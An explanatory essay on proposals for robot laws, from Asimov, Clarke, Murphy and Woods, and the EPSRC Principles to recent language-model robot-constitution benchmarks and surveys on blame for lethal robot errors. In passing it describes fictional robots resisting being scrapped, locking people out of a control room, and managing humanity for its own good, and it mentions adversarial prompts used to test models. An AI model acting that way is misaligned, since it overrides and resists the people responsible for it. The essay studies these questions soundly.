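# Robot laws that make people responsible: Clarke, Murphy and Woods, and the EPSRC Principles

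## Asimov's laws and the move from rules for robots to duties for people

The Three Laws of Robotics, which the American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented for his stories, require a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself. Since the early 1990s, some researchers and engineers have argued that rules for real robots should instead bind the people who design, make, sell, deploy, own and operate them. Roger Clarke, an information-technology consultant, critiqued Asimov's laws in 1993 and 1994. The roboticist Robin Murphy and the automation-safety researcher David Woods published three replacement laws in 2009. In 2010, a group at a retreat held by two British research councils drafted five principles, known as the EPSRC Principles after one of the councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council.

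Closely paraphrased, the laws are these:

1. A robot "may not injure a human being", and it may not let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must do what people order it to do, unless the order would break the First Law.
3. A robot "must protect its own existence", provided that this breaks neither of the laws above it.

According to Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), Asimov worked out the laws with the editor John W. Campbell in 1940. The First Law appeared alone in the story "Liar!" in May 1941, and all three appeared together in "Runaround" in March 1942 (*Laws of Robotics*, The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction).

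Asimov's laws are listed in order of priority. A robot refuses a command to hurt someone because the First Law outranks the Second, and it walks into danger on command because the Second outranks the Third. In "Runaround", the ranking fails to settle a conflict between the Second and Third Laws. A robot with a strong tendency to protect itself receives a weak order to approach something dangerous, and it circles the danger at the distance where the order and the tendency balance.

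To follow such rules, a machine needs abilities that Asimov simply gave his robots. It has to tell a human from a robot, and an order from a casual request, as Clarke pointed out. It needs some notion of harm, which may have to cover hurt feelings as well as broken bones. It also has to predict the results of acting and of doing nothing, and weigh them against each other. In Asimov's first robot story, the robot Robbie sweeps a girl out of the path of a tractor without slowing down and knocks the breath out of her. Read literally, the First Law forbids hurting her, so Robbie's action is permissible only if he judges that the tractor would have done her more harm.

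In *Beyond Asimov*, Murphy and Woods (2009) wrote that Asimov's stories mostly assume robots with the perception and reasoning of a child, and that the robots of their day lacked these abilities. Many machines that "recognised" people were reacting to heat or motion, which works only in narrow settings, and robots could not hold open-ended conversations. Language models now do so routinely. If the case against Asimov's laws rested on what robots cannot do, it would weaken as robots improved.

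The main objection to Asimov's laws is that they place responsibility on robots instead of people. Murphy and Woods say the First Law's biggest problem is that it makes the robot the responsible party in every matter of safety. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, the formal publication of the EPSRC Principles, also mention the practical difficulties. But they give most weight to an objection that better cameras would not resolve: Asimov's laws treat robots as if they were people, when any real law has to bind the humans who design and use them.

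### Behaviour, prevention and answering for harm

People arguing about robot laws often confuse three separate questions. Suppose a delivery robot, a knee-high box on wheels that carries groceries along the pavement, turns a corner and knocks over a pedestrian.

Asimov's laws are rules for how a robot should behave. Other rules of this kind might require a robot to slow down at a corner, or to stop when a parked van blocks its camera.

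The manufacturer could have tested the robot at blind corners beforehand, and the delivery company could have kept it off a crowded street at lunchtime. These are jobs for people, and the robot's programming does not determine who has to do them.

When a robot knocks down a pedestrian, careful testing beforehand does not settle who is responsible. The company might have run every sensible test and still owe the pedestrian an explanation and compensation.

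Asimov's laws cover only how robots behave. In the stories, the manufacturer also takes steps to prevent harm. It builds the laws into every robot brain, and it only leases its robots, so that it can withdraw old models after 25 years at most. These are duties for people, but the laws do not include them.

The vocabulary of answering for harm needs some care as well, because writers use "responsible" for several different things.

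Moral responsibility means being a fit target of blame or praise for what happened. If an engineer at the manufacturer knew that the sensors missed people at blind corners and approved the robot for sale anyway, the engineer is a fit target of blame but, on the usual view, the robot is not. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, compare a machine that causes harm in ignorance to a toaster that catches fire, because nobody can blame the toaster, although its designers may be at fault.

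Accountability means having to explain one's decisions to others, and facing consequences if the explanation fails. The delivery company's head of operations may have to tell the city why the robot was on that street at that hour. If the explanation is good, the requirement of accountability has been met and nobody deserves blame. Murphy and Woods describe a cycle in which people make decisions knowing that others may call them to account, and prepare for it. A robot would have to take part in that cycle itself to count as a moral agent. A log of sensor readings would presumably not be enough, since somebody would still have to explain why they chose the route.

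Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm, and it may exist without moral fault. If the law makes manufacturers pay for defects however careful they were, the manufacturer may owe the pedestrian the cost of a broken wrist even though every engineer did good work. Murphy and Woods note that a robot is legally a product, so its owner or manufacturer is liable for what it does. They find it hard to imagine this changing unless robots gain a status like that of corporations. More than one party may have to pay, as when a robot malfunctions partly because of its design and partly because the user modified it. Boden and colleagues describe such a case, in which designer and user might share the fault.

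After a single collision, therefore, an engineer can be to blame, a manager can have to explain what happened, and a company can have to pay for the damage. The question "who is responsible?" doesn't distinguish between these kinds of responsibility, so people who answer it differently may not be disagreeing.

### Functional and operational morality

Murphy and Woods describe the change from rules for robots to duties for people using two terms from *Moral Machines*, a book by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. Asimov's laws depend on functional morality, the assumption that a robot can perceive and reason well enough to make moral decisions. Operational morality is the view that a robot's actions trace back to the decisions of those who make, deploy and handle it. On that view, the causes of the delivery robot's collision go back to well before it reached the corner, perhaps to a budget that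 left out a side-facing sensor or to a dispatcher's choice of street.

Wallach's own writing gives "operational" a narrower meaning. In *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges*, operational morality is a stage in the development of machines, and engineers' ordinary concern with safe and reliable tools will merge into it. Philosophy Now's *The Conscience Of The Machine* describes a machine as operationally moral to the extent that its designers can predict every situation it will meet. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach holds that once a robot is likely to meet situations nobody anticipated, engineers will have to give it some way of evaluating courses of action for itself. Murphy and Woods think operational morality will always apply, even in situations designers cannot foresee. They argue that however autonomous robots become, accountability and liability will still trace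 back to people.

The two positions conflict less than the shared term suggests, because Wallach is mainly concerned with how the robot should behave, and Murphy and Woods with who answers for it. The robot's behaviour also matters for its own sake. Allen and colleagues point out that hundreds of engineers in different companies may contribute to a single machine, and that possibly none of them understands how the whole will react to something new. Saying that the machine is not to blame then does little to protect the person in its path. Allen and colleagues want machines that can detect possible harm and choose accordingly.

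That seems right, and this ability would make a delivery robot better. But however well the robot reasons, a person or a company still has to decide whether it is good enough to send out among pedestrians. Murphy and Woods accept that their own laws require more capable robots, which they call ironic.

It is debatable whether Murphy and Woods left functional morality behind altogether. IEEE Computer Society's *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) groups their laws with Asimov's on the ground that both assume a robot able to make moral decisions. The wording lends this some support, since the alternative first law begins "A human may not" but the other two begin "A robot must". Murphy and Woods, however, explain those two as requirements on how people build robots. That is clearly the better reading of the alternative third law, which requires that a robot "be endowed with" a certain ability,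 because the robot's builders have to provide it.

### Asimov's comparison with a knife

Asimov did not quite see himself as having given robots duties that belong to people, though it looks that way so far. In *Isaac Asimov And The Three Laws* (1981), a one-page guest commentary for the home-computing magazine *Compute!*, he wrote that the laws were obvious from the start and that they apply to every tool people use.

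Asimov's example is a knife. It must be safe to use, so it has a handle. It must cut well, so it has a sharp edge, provided that the edge is safe. It must also hold together while it cuts, so its maker chooses a tough material that keeps an edge and does not snap, provided that this does not make the knife less safe or effective. Safety comes first, then effectiveness, then durability, which is the ranking of the Three Laws without the reference to robots. Asimov also finds this ranking in the United States Constitution and in sensible attitudes to diet and exercise.

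A knife can't decide anything, so the person who fits its handle is the one who complies with what Asimov calls the "first law of knifedom". On this reading, the Three Laws are requirements on toolmakers, which the makers of robots happen to meet by building them into the machine. Asimov also focuses on people when he answers whether his laws would ever govern real robots. He wrote that they would, because rational people have no other way of dealing with robots, or with anything else, but he added that he always remembers, sadly, that human beings are not always rational. Boden and colleagues start from much the same view when they call robots "simply tools of various kinds, albeit very special tools".

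The comparison has limits. A handle protects the fingers whatever the blade is cutting and needs no understanding to do so, but a robot under the First Law has to judge each situation, which brings back the need for functional morality. Asimov's essay also covers only the design of the tool. If the handle comes off in use, he does not say who has to explain the failure or pay for the injury. The later authors differ from him more clearly on this question of responsibility than on what a robot is.

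### The proposals and their status

The main dates are these:

- 1942: Asimov states all three laws in "Runaround".
- 1993–94: Clarke publishes a two-part article in the magazine *Computer* on whether rules like Asimov's could reliably control real machines.
- 2007: McCauley (2007), in *AI Armageddon and the Three Laws of Robotics*, takes up the laws after asking AI and robotics researchers by e-mail whether anyone could implement them. The replies are on a web page, the University of Memphis's *The 3 Laws of Robotics*.
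- 2009: Murphy and Woods publish the alternative laws. Ohio State University's *Want responsible robotics?*, an announcement from Woods's university, describes their focus as the organisations that develop and deploy robots.
- 2010–11: The retreat group drafts the EPSRC Principles in September 2010, and the research council puts them online in 2011.
- 2017: The journal *Connection Science* formally publishes the EPSRC Principles, with only minor editorial corrections.

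Many other lists followed. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019) starts with Asimov, Murphy and Woods and the EPSRC Principles, then covers more than a dozen later sets from companies, professional societies, a committee of the British House of Lords and others. It credits Asimov with establishing that robots should be governed by principles, and notes that many of the later sets respond directly to his.

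None of the proposals in the list of dates is law, despite their titles. Asimov's laws are a literary device. Murphy and Woods offered theirs to stimulate debate, and Boden and colleagues write that their rules are "not intended as hard-and-fast laws". In 2016 a British Standard, BS 8611, incorporated the EPSRC Principles, but it is a guide to ethical design, not a statute. The pedestrian with the broken wrist could not sue anyone for breaching an EPSRC Principle or one of Murphy and Woods's alternative laws, and would have to rely on ordinary law, such as the law on defective products.

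## Roger Clarke's extension of Asimov's laws and the duties drawn from it

Asimov's robot stories are usually about something going wrong. Clarke read them as thought experiments that treat the laws as a machine's specification and work out what the machine would do in a given situation. He wanted to know whether such rules could reliably control semi-autonomous machines outside fiction. He admitted that testing the laws this way might seem unfair to Asimov, who wrote them to produce plots. But by the 1990s the laws were so well known that Clarke thought they influenced working roboticists and programmers, perhaps without their noticing.

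### Weaknesses of the three laws

Part 1, from December 1993, groups the failures by cause. Some come from the wording of orders and laws. In one story, a robot told to pull a bar towards itself "firmly" bends it, because a robot's firm pull is far stronger than a person's. The word "human" is more dangerous. A robot's designers have to describe what a human is, and if they do so by skin colour or accent, the robot can obey the First Law exactly and still attack anyone the description leaves out.

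Even clearly worded laws would leave a robot with a lot to judge. Many of its actions put somebody at slight risk, so it has to decide how much risk to tolerate. It also has to decide whether to obey a child, or an intelligent adult who hasn't foreseen an order's consequences. The First Law makes no provision for a terrorist who threatens a crowd. Some of Asimov's robots settle such cases by counting the people on each side, because weighing their talents and usefulness would take too long.

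Asimov dealt with hard cases by making the laws more elaborate. In the later novels, their strength varies with the robot and its circumstances, and causing harm by acting generally counts for more than allowing it by doing nothing, so predicting what a robot will do means taking all of this into account. Deadlock is still possible, either between two laws, as in "Runaround", or within one, when two people are in equal danger and the robot can save only one of them. A programmer can break the tie by having the robot choose at random, but then nobody can predict its choice. Clarke also found a simpler problem that Asimov seems to have missed. If an order to wait suspends a robot's other functions, an intruder can disable a robot guard by telling it to wait.

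Other problems fall on the people in charge. In "Little Lost Robot", robots keep "rescuing" workers from brief and fairly harmless doses of radiation, so officials obtain robots whose First Law forbids injuring people but doesn't require saving them. Such a robot could drop a weight above someone, confident of catching it in time, and then not catch it. An owner therefore needs a way to check which laws a robot has. In another story, a robot can hold an energy beam steadier than people can, so it locks them out of the control room as the safe course under the First Law.

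Robots may also outlast the values of the people who made them. Clarke expected those values to be scattered through the software, with no single part that a later generation could take out and replace. Robots that obeyed the Third Law would resist being scrapped.

### The additional laws

Part 2, from January 1994, starts with Asimov's own revision of his laws. In the 1985 novel *Robots and Empire*, robots conclude that humanity as a whole matters more than any one human, and they adopt a Zeroth Law that overrides the First. It forbids a robot to injure humanity or to let it come to harm by inaction. A roboticist in the novel objects that nobody can point to humanity or see an injury to it. Clarke worries about control, because estimating what an act will do to a whole species is far harder than estimating what it will do to one person. A robot that believes it can make the estimate has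 a reason to manage people for their own good, as Asimov's later robots do.

Clarke kept the Zeroth Law but argued that even the revised set fails to explain how Asimov's robots behave. The stories rely on further laws that Asimov never wrote down. With these added, the extended set runs as follows, in paraphrase:

- Meta-Law: a robot may act only if the laws govern its actions.
- Law Zero: Asimov's Zeroth Law, unchanged.
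- Law One: Asimov's First Law.
- Law Two: a robot must obey human beings and, after them, the robots that supervise it.
- Law Three: it must protect the robots that supervise it and, after them, itself.
- Law Four: it must carry out the duties in its programming.
- Procreation Law: it may not help to design or build a robot unless the laws will govern the new robot too.

Laws One to Four each give way to the laws above them.

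The Meta-Law comes from a claim in Asimov's first robot story that a robot would stop working long before enough could go wrong to alter its First Law. For that to be true, part of the robot has to monitor the rest and either report the fault or shut the robot down when the laws no longer control it. Clarke compared this part to a conscience and doubted that engineers, or perhaps even logicians, could build it. He concluded that no robot's behaviour can be fully automatic, because someone outside the robot has to design and maintain it.

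Asimov's laws govern dealings between robots and people, but in several of his stories one robot is in charge of others. Under those laws, the subordinates obey their supervisor only if a human has told them to, and someone then has to work out what that instruction covers. Clarke's clauses on supervising robots avoid this problem by making obedience to the supervisor a standing law. Because the subordinates depend on their supervisor, they must also protect it, even if doing so destroys them. This creates a chain of command, and Clarke was uneasy about whoever is at the top. He wanted checks across the hierarchy, like those between branches of government, so that no single robot has final authority.

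Law Four requires a robot to perform its programmed duties even when nobody is giving it orders. The original laws don't require this, so under them the owner of a cleaning robot would have to tell it to clean every morning.

The Procreation Law applies to factories where robots build other robots. Without it, a robot could build a machine that lacks the laws and still obey them all itself. Human manufacturers could also build such a machine, and a law for robots doesn't apply to them. The robots' code therefore depends on a law for people, and Clarke noted that it would have to be illegal for manufacturers to make a robot outside the laws.

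Clarke saw the longer list as a warning rather than a solution, because Asimov's three short laws had grown into something so legalistic and could still fail. He thought a real set of laws would need a basis in ethics as well as engineering. It would also have to come from a political process, which he expected to produce generalities too vague for any programmer to implement.

### The poisoned milk

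A murder in Asimov's fiction shows why giving each robot more laws would not be enough. The murderer tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk. As far as the robot can tell, this hurts nobody, so the Second Law applies and it obeys. The murderer then tells a second robot, which does not know about the chemical, to serve the milk. It also obeys, and the person who drinks the milk dies.

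Neither robot knowingly harmed anyone. A character in Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* complains that roboticists have deceived the public by leaving the words "to its knowledge" out of the First Law, which really forbids a robot only from doing what it knows would injure a human being.

Clarke's additional laws would not have saved the victim. The Meta-Law is satisfied because both robots are subject to the laws. A supervising robot could help only if it knew of both orders, and the murderer could bypass it because a subordinate robot must obey a human's order over its supervisor's. A better sensor might detect this poison, but it would be less useful against two ingredients that are harmless until a third robot mixes them.

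Somebody who knew about both tasks could lock up the chemicals, keep a record of what goes into food, or set the serving robot to refuse anything that did not come from the kitchen. Neither robot's designer can be relied on to do this, since they may not know that the other robot exists. The job falls to whoever puts the two to work in the same house. Clarke's general point is that a set of laws for robots has to be part of a larger system. The milk case suggests that this system needs an overseer who can see all of it.

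### The laws as guidelines for people

Midway through Part 2, Clarke wrote that one could try to build the laws into robots, or take their content as guidance for the people who conceive, design, test, use and maintain robotic systems. From there, the article takes the second approach. Clarke had a wide range of machines in mind, because he thought many computer systems of the day, such as chemical plant controls, were arguably robots already.

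Asimov's laws protect every human equally and give a robot's owner no special standing. Clarke contrasted this with ordinary computing, in which a system serves the organisation that pays for it. He wanted professional bodies to recognise everyone a system affects. By then, consumer representatives had begun to help set the requirements for electronic payment systems, and governments faced calls to delay large projects until the public had discussed an independent statement of their effects. For a pavement delivery robot, the people affected would include pedestrians who neither bought the robot nor use it.

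Designers should also treat people as part of the system, including those who read the dials, act on the figure on the screen, or use a cash machine alone at night. Clarke complained that programmers still tended to think of the machine in isolation from them. He wanted programmers to consider the technology in use, including the manual procedures around it.

Clarke considers a decision a candidate for automation if it is structured, meaning that a known procedure can settle it from well-defined data. Unstructured decisions should stay with people, who can notice when the usual criteria don't fit. In Asimov's fiction, for example, household robots tidy away the evidence at a murder scene because nobody thought to tell them to leave it. Clarke adds a reason he calls "arational": people would rather suffer from the mistakes of a human, whose incompetence they understand, than from those of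 a machine that fails mysteriously.

Research can turn an unstructured decision into a structured one, and a structured decision can become unstructured, for example when a family of viruses mutates faster than anyone can update a diagnostic program. So the duty does not depend on what computers could do in 1994, but somebody has to keep checking which decisions are structured. Clarke also wanted systems that make users exercise their own expertise and do not present their output with more authority than it deserves.

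Somebody must make sure that any laws built into a robot are working at all times, and that designers follow any guidelines they have. Clarke therefore asked for a second layer of controls to audit the first. The officials in "Little Lost Robot" created their own danger by altering the First Law, which is the sort of change an audit should find.

Clarke also wanted the law to settle in advance who is legally responsible for harm. The parties could still dispute the amount in court, but a party that knows it will have to pay has a reason to take care. This is fairly easy in Asimov's world, because the manufacturer usually still owns the robot. In most real jurisdictions, Clarke found great uncertainty, gaps in protection, high costs and long delays. Present-day law has several ways of identifying a responsible party beforehand, and this demand is probably the part of the article that has held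 up best.

The last duty falls on professional bodies such as the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for Computing Machinery, which Clarke asked to re-examine their codes of ethics. These codes generally ignored both the effects of such machines and the weakness of the institutions meant to cope with them. Clarke expected legislatures to add enforcement once the standards had matured.

### Whether rules can constrain robots

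Clarke concludes that Asimov's stories, taken together, prove that nobody can reliably constrain robots by giving them a set of rules, although Asimov set out to show that rules could keep robots safe.

How far fiction supports this depends on what "reliably" means. If it means "without exception", one coherent story is enough to refute the claim, and the milk murder shows that two robots can each obey the First Law and together kill someone. If it means "nearly always", stories are poor evidence, because Asimov chose cases in which the laws failed and left out robots' uneventful days. He wrote with relief that the laws' wording always seemed to give him a new angle for a story.

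The stories also concern only Asimov's laws. Chesterman (2023), a legal scholar, regards these as a cultural touchstone more than a serious scientific proposal. If he is right, their failure is weak evidence against rules that engineers write in earnest. Clarke's argument for extending the verdict to every possible set is that words need interpreting and robots never know everything, so any general rule leaves something to the robot's judgement. This supports his more cautious statement a few lines later, that many of the weaknesses are *likely* to appear in any code of conduct for robots, but it doesn't show how serious they will be.

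*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a demonstration in which a planner proposes points where a robot could intercept a person heading for danger. A simulator predicts the result of each option, and a program called a governor ranks the options by Asimov's laws. The ranking is straightforward because engineers have already decided which locations are dangerous, so the governor does not have to determine what counts as harm.

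Language models can take rules in ordinary English, which allows something closer to the laws in Asimov's stories. A robot constitution is a written list of rules given to a language model that plans a robot's actions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes Asimov's laws, with and without the Zeroth Law, among its handwritten examples.

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) made test questions from science fiction in *SciFi-Benchmark*. They had a language model recall 824 works, mostly fiction, pick out the moments when a machine made a decision, and write alternative courses of action for each. Human raters judged 264 answers to 51 of the resulting questions. The raters approved of what the machines did in the original works 21.2% of the time. They approved of a current model's answers 79.4% of the time, and 95.8% when the model also had a constitution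 drawn from a separate part of the same material. Under prompts designed to make the model misbehave, the constitution raised its approval rate from 23.3% to 92.3%.

As late as 2019, Clarke wrote in *Regulatory Alternatives for AI* that there was no way to encode human values in a machine. That now looks too strong, since a page of written rules greatly changed the model's choices in the direction people wanted.

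It did not make them strictly reliable, since about one judgement in 24 still went against the raters on questions where the raters agreed among themselves. Sermanet and colleagues say their rules are only for research, not for uses that need a safety guarantee. The test also takes place entirely in words. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) states the general objection in its title, and the poisoned milk example shows one reason for it. A written question describes the situation, but the serving robot's difficulty was that nobody had told it what was in the glass.

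*Inspect Robots* (2026) tests something closer to that difficulty. It gives current language models camera images of the scene and control of a pair of robot arms, and measures how often they refuse unsafe instructions. One instruction is to put a can on a burner, but the can contains compressed air. Another is to put a black brick into a pot of water, but the brick is a lithium power bank. The wording of these instructions isn't alarming, so a rule against causing harm doesn't help until the model has recognised the object.

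Recognition is a weak point, judging by results from ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark for physical safety. According to the summary in *ARC* (2026), models understood risks better from text than from video, and none reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot body. *ARC* adds that a good score would not settle what a given robot is authorised to do at a given site. Somebody has to decide that, and it is the same kind of decision as whether to let the milk robot near the chemicals.

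### Whether the objections also apply to rules for people

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) lists three flawed assumptions behind Asimov's laws: that programmers are willing to build the laws in, that they are able to, and that the machine cannot get past them. A duty for people can directly address programmers' willingness, but many of Clarke's objections to the laws for robots also apply to it.

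The duties are still ambiguous, because a duty to consider everyone "affected" by a robot needs as much interpretation as a ban on "harm". Clarke (2020) accepts this in *Principles for Responsible AI*, where he warns professionals not to mistake principles for a recipe and points out that principles conflict with one another. His example is again Robbie and the tractor, this time as a clash between a duty to make a system perform its function and a duty to protect people's physical safety. No formula settles such a clash, so designers have to make a value judgement. On larger questions, executives have to decide after consulting regulators and the people affected.

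The milk problem also arises with people. A sensor maker sells a part that works well in daylight, a robot maker fits it, and a delivery company sends the robot out at dusk. Each company's work may be defensible, but together they have produced a robot that doesn't detect pedestrians. People can also break a rule on purpose, as when a manager with a deadline skips a required test. Asimov's robots can't, because the laws are part of their brains.

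Rules for people have some advantages. People who are unsure what a rule means can ask, and a court can settle the matter for everyone. A legislature can amend a duty without recalling every robot built to follow the old one, which makes it easier to deal with changing values. The threat of having to pay gives a company, unlike a machine, a reason to be careful.

Most importantly here, a duty for people is still useful after someone has broken it. If the delivery company had a duty to inspect its sensors and did not, the breach helps to establish who must explain the collision and who must compensate the pedestrian. When a robot breaks the First Law, people learn only that the robot went wrong. So unreliability, which Clarke thought fatal to laws for robots, is a serious but lesser defect in duties for people.

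### Clarke's later principles

In 2019 Clarke published three linked articles on artificial intelligence in general, which keep much of his 1994 advice. In *Why the World Wants Controls over Artificial Intelligence*, Clarke (2019) quotes his earlier passage on giving people and robots the work that each does better, and adds a scale of seven degrees of autonomy. At one end the human acts alone, and at the other the machine does. In between, the machine may recommend an action, announce one that a human can veto, or act and let a human interrupt.

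The same article is more exact about who is responsible. Clarke divides the supply chain into researchers, engineers who turn the research into devices, developers who build systems from the devices, purveyors who install them, and users. Each bears moral responsibility for resulting harm and should have legal obligations that match its role. This partly solves the milk problem among companies, though Clarke doesn't say which of the five should oversee the whole chain.

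Clarke (2019) drew the duties in *Principles and Business Processes for Responsible AI* from 30 existing documents by governments, companies, campaign groups, academics and professional bodies. He extracted their demands and merged the overlapping ones into 50 principles, each phrased as an instruction, under ten themes. On average, a document covered only ten of the 50, even with generous scoring. Documents from companies, industry groups and professional associations covered 13% on average, and those from governments, academics and non-governmental organisations between 23% and 25%. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines covered the most, at 74%. Because the documents were scored against Clarke's own merged list, these figures measure breadth, not whether the principles work.

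Several of the 50 principles make the old duties more demanding. In 1994 designers were expected to recognise everyone affected, whereas now an organisation should assess the risks from each group's point of view as well as its own. It should have controls to make sure that its safeguards are working, and it should audit both the safeguards and the controls. Anyone should be able to find out easily which organisation is responsible.

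One of the list's principles on human control allows machines to replace people where the machines are demonstrably more capable, which relaxes the 1994 position. But another requires human review before any action, and there is no time for that when a robot is about to hit a pedestrian. In the 2020 guide, Clarke acknowledged that a line has to be drawn somewhere between correcting a vehicle's steering and choosing a target or deciding a defendant's guilt, and left professionals to decide where in each case.

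Clarke's opinion of voluntary codes changed more. In 1994 he had looked to the professions to act first, with legislation to follow. By 2019, in *Regulatory Alternatives for AI*, he judged that self-regulation by companies almost always fails the people it is supposed to protect, because directors have to put the company's interests first. He wrote that industry codes mostly serve to hold off real regulation. He was almost as critical of the professional associations, whose new principles relied on phrases such as "should" and "are encouraged to".

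Clarke's alternative is co-regulation. A parliament passes a statute setting the general principles, enforcement powers and penalties. A separate body, which must include the people the rules are meant to protect, negotiates the detailed code, and an adequately funded regulator enforces it. Clarke also suggested strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for the operators of drones and driverless cars, because it would make them assess risks more carefully. He conceded that effective co-regulation is hard to find and that the negotiations tend to exclude less powerful parties. In Australia, broadcasters, telephone companies and banks all have enforceable codes, but he thought these gave the appearance of regulation without stopping the conduct the public objected to.

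## What roboticists said when asked about robot laws and blame

Clarke tested Asimov's laws against stories in which they fail, while Lee McCauley, a robotics researcher at the University of Memphis, asked people who worked on robots about them. He wondered whether anyone in the field had seriously thought about implementing the laws. He e-mailed a handful of AI and robotics researchers, some he knew personally and others he knew only from their papers, and nearly all of them answered. The University of Memphis page includes replies from five of them.

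McCauley wrote in the e-mail that the media and Hollywood had made the public afraid of intelligent robots. He described the laws as embedded so deeply in a robot's brain that the robot could not break them, and asked an engineering question: how feasible they might be to implement in future. He did not ask whether robots ought to have such laws, or who should be held responsible when a robot hurts someone, but some respondents discussed these questions anyway.

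### Whether anyone could build the laws

The most common objection was that nobody knew how to make a robot follow the laws. Doug Blank, a computer scientist at Bryn Mawr College, wrote that most robots could not recognise a person by sight, and he called "person" the easiest of the concepts the laws require. A robot would also have to recognise harm, intentions and itself, and then predict the results of its actions. James Kuffner of Carnegie Mellon University asked how anyone would encode "come to harm" in a machine that works only with logic and numbers. Aaron Sloman, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Birmingham, pointed out that harm is vague even to people. A parent who grabs and scolds a child heading for danger is behaving well, but people might call the same treatment harmful if it came from a stranger.

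David Bourne, also of Carnegie Mellon, said that nobody can know with absolute certainty whether a given instruction will drive a robot through a human being. Better hardware would not remove this limit. The robot can look before it moves its arm, but it may fail to see the danger. Looking is also an action, so the robot would have to check the consequences of looking, then the consequences of that check, and so on without end. Bourne still thought the robot should look. This makes the First Law something like a standard of care rather than a guarantee, and somebody has to decide how much looking is enough.

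Kuffner's objection mostly no longer applies, because a language model can work with the word "harm" without anyone translating it into logic. Blank's objection is weaker than it was, while Bourne's is as strong as before.

Blank and Maja Matarić of the University of Southern California also doubted that a capable robot would contain anything resembling the laws. Matarić said that every roboticist knows them, but nobody takes them seriously enough to put them in a textbook. The software that keeps a robot safe is complex and spread over many parts, and it doesn't break down easily into a ranked list. She added that the general aims behind the laws are a priority for any robot that works around people.

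Blank expected the behaviour of an intelligent robot to emerge from many lower-level systems. Engineers could not write the laws into those systems because they would not know the internal language, just as surgeons cannot stop people breaking the law by adjusting their neurons. He guessed that if somebody simply told the robot the rules, it would follow them about as well as humans follow spoken rules. That describes a language model with a robot constitution fairly well.

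Asimov's Second Law puts obedience above self-protection, but Bourne noticed that most real robots refuse a command to move faster or push harder than their design allows. He approved, because people make so many mistakes when they program. He compared Asimov's ranking to a military chain of command, in which a private goes to his death on the orders of an officer who supposedly knows more. Armies make exceptions for commanders on the spot, and a tribunal decides afterwards who was right, but Asimov's laws have no tribunal.

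### Sloman on whether anyone should build them

Sloman thought McCauley had skipped the question of whether anyone *should* build Asimov's laws into a robot. He called the laws "pretty silly" and a form of racialism or speciesism. If a robot is as intelligent as a person, has been around as long and has as many friends and dependants, Sloman saw no reason to hold it to different ethical laws from everyone else, and he thought imposing Asimov's laws would be unethical in some cases. He also thought that if people find ways of educating one another that stop producing human monsters, the same methods should work on machines with human-like intelligence.

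Sloman wrote that designers of robots that are not human-like have the same responsibilities as anyone who designs a complex and potentially harmful system, such as a nuclear power plant, a chemical plant, a giant dam or a weapon. By this reasoning, the designer of a delivery robot has the same responsibilities as the designer of a chemical plant, even though the robot can do less harm.

Asimov's laws are therefore unnecessary, because a human-like robot should live by the same morality as humans, and the designer of any other robot already has duties. The argument is neat, but it divides robots into only two sorts. A robot that runs on a current language model can discuss harm and refuse a request, yet it hardly has dependants. When deciding who is responsible for an accident, we should probably treat it like the chemical plant, because a company chose to build and deploy it.

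Sloman also mentions only designers, although a chemical plant has owners, operators and inspectors too. He expected most threats from robots to be tiny by comparison, partly because progress in AI was so hard, a reason that no longer holds.

In his 2007 article, McCauley himself concluded that people need not fear a robot rebellion. He called for personal responsibility but also suggested ways to build safety constraints into intelligent robots.

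Five replies from researchers McCauley picked cannot show how common any of these opinions were. The arguments have to be judged on their merits, and most of them are sound. The researchers said very little about blame, apart from Sloman's remark about designers and Bourne's about tribunals.

### A survey about lethal errors

Lilia Moshkina and Ronald Arkin, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, did ask about blame, and they asked far more people. Their online survey, reported in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (2007), was about robots that can use lethal force in war. The US Army Research Office paid for it. The same project was designing an "artificial conscience", software meant to keep an armed robot within the laws of war.

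Moshkina and Arkin looked for roboticists through advertisements in the newsletter and magazine of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, handouts at three robotics events and posts to robotics newsgroups. They looked for everyone else through online discussion groups and press articles, including one in *The Economist*. They also wrote to 268 legislators in Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 responded. Other volunteers had to request a personal link, partly so that nobody could answer more than once.

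When the survey closed in October 2007, 517 people had responded and 430 of the responses were usable. Of these respondents, 234 reported experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking. These groups overlap, and 27% of the roboticists also had military experience. The 116 respondents with none of the three kinds of experience represented the general public.

The survey compared a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control and an autonomous robot, which makes its own decisions, including the decision to use lethal force. Respondents rated the extent to which several parties could be responsible if the soldier or robot took a human life in error. They rated each party separately, from "very significantly" to "not at all", and could blame everyone or nobody, so the percentages do not add up to 100.

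The figures in the table come from a shorter paper by Moshkina and Arkin, also called *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, which covers only the roboticists. Each figure is the share of roboticists who held that party significantly or very significantly responsible. A dash means the question did not list that party.

| Party | Soldier's error | Error of a robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot's error |
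|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 88% | 90% | – |
| Higher-level military authorities | 74% | 69% | 79% |
| Robot designer | – | 42% | 71% |
| Politicians | 46% | 49% | 60% |
| Robot itself | – | 19% | 40% |

When a soldier controlled the robot, the roboticists treated its error almost exactly like the soldier's own. When the robot decided for itself, they held every remaining party more responsible, with the clearest increase for the designer. But the question about the autonomous robot did not include a soldier, or anyone else at the scene, among the parties they could blame. An officer who switched the robot on and walked away would have to count under "higher-level military authorities", if at all.

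Roboticists held their own profession responsible about as often as the other groups did. In Moshkina and Arkin's technical report, 71% of roboticists held the designer of an autonomous robot responsible, compared with 75% of the public, 72% of people with military experience and 70% of policymakers. The groups differed more over the robot itself. It got significant blame from 45% of the public and 40% of both roboticists and policymakers, but from only 33% of those with military experience, who generally assigned less blame to anyone.

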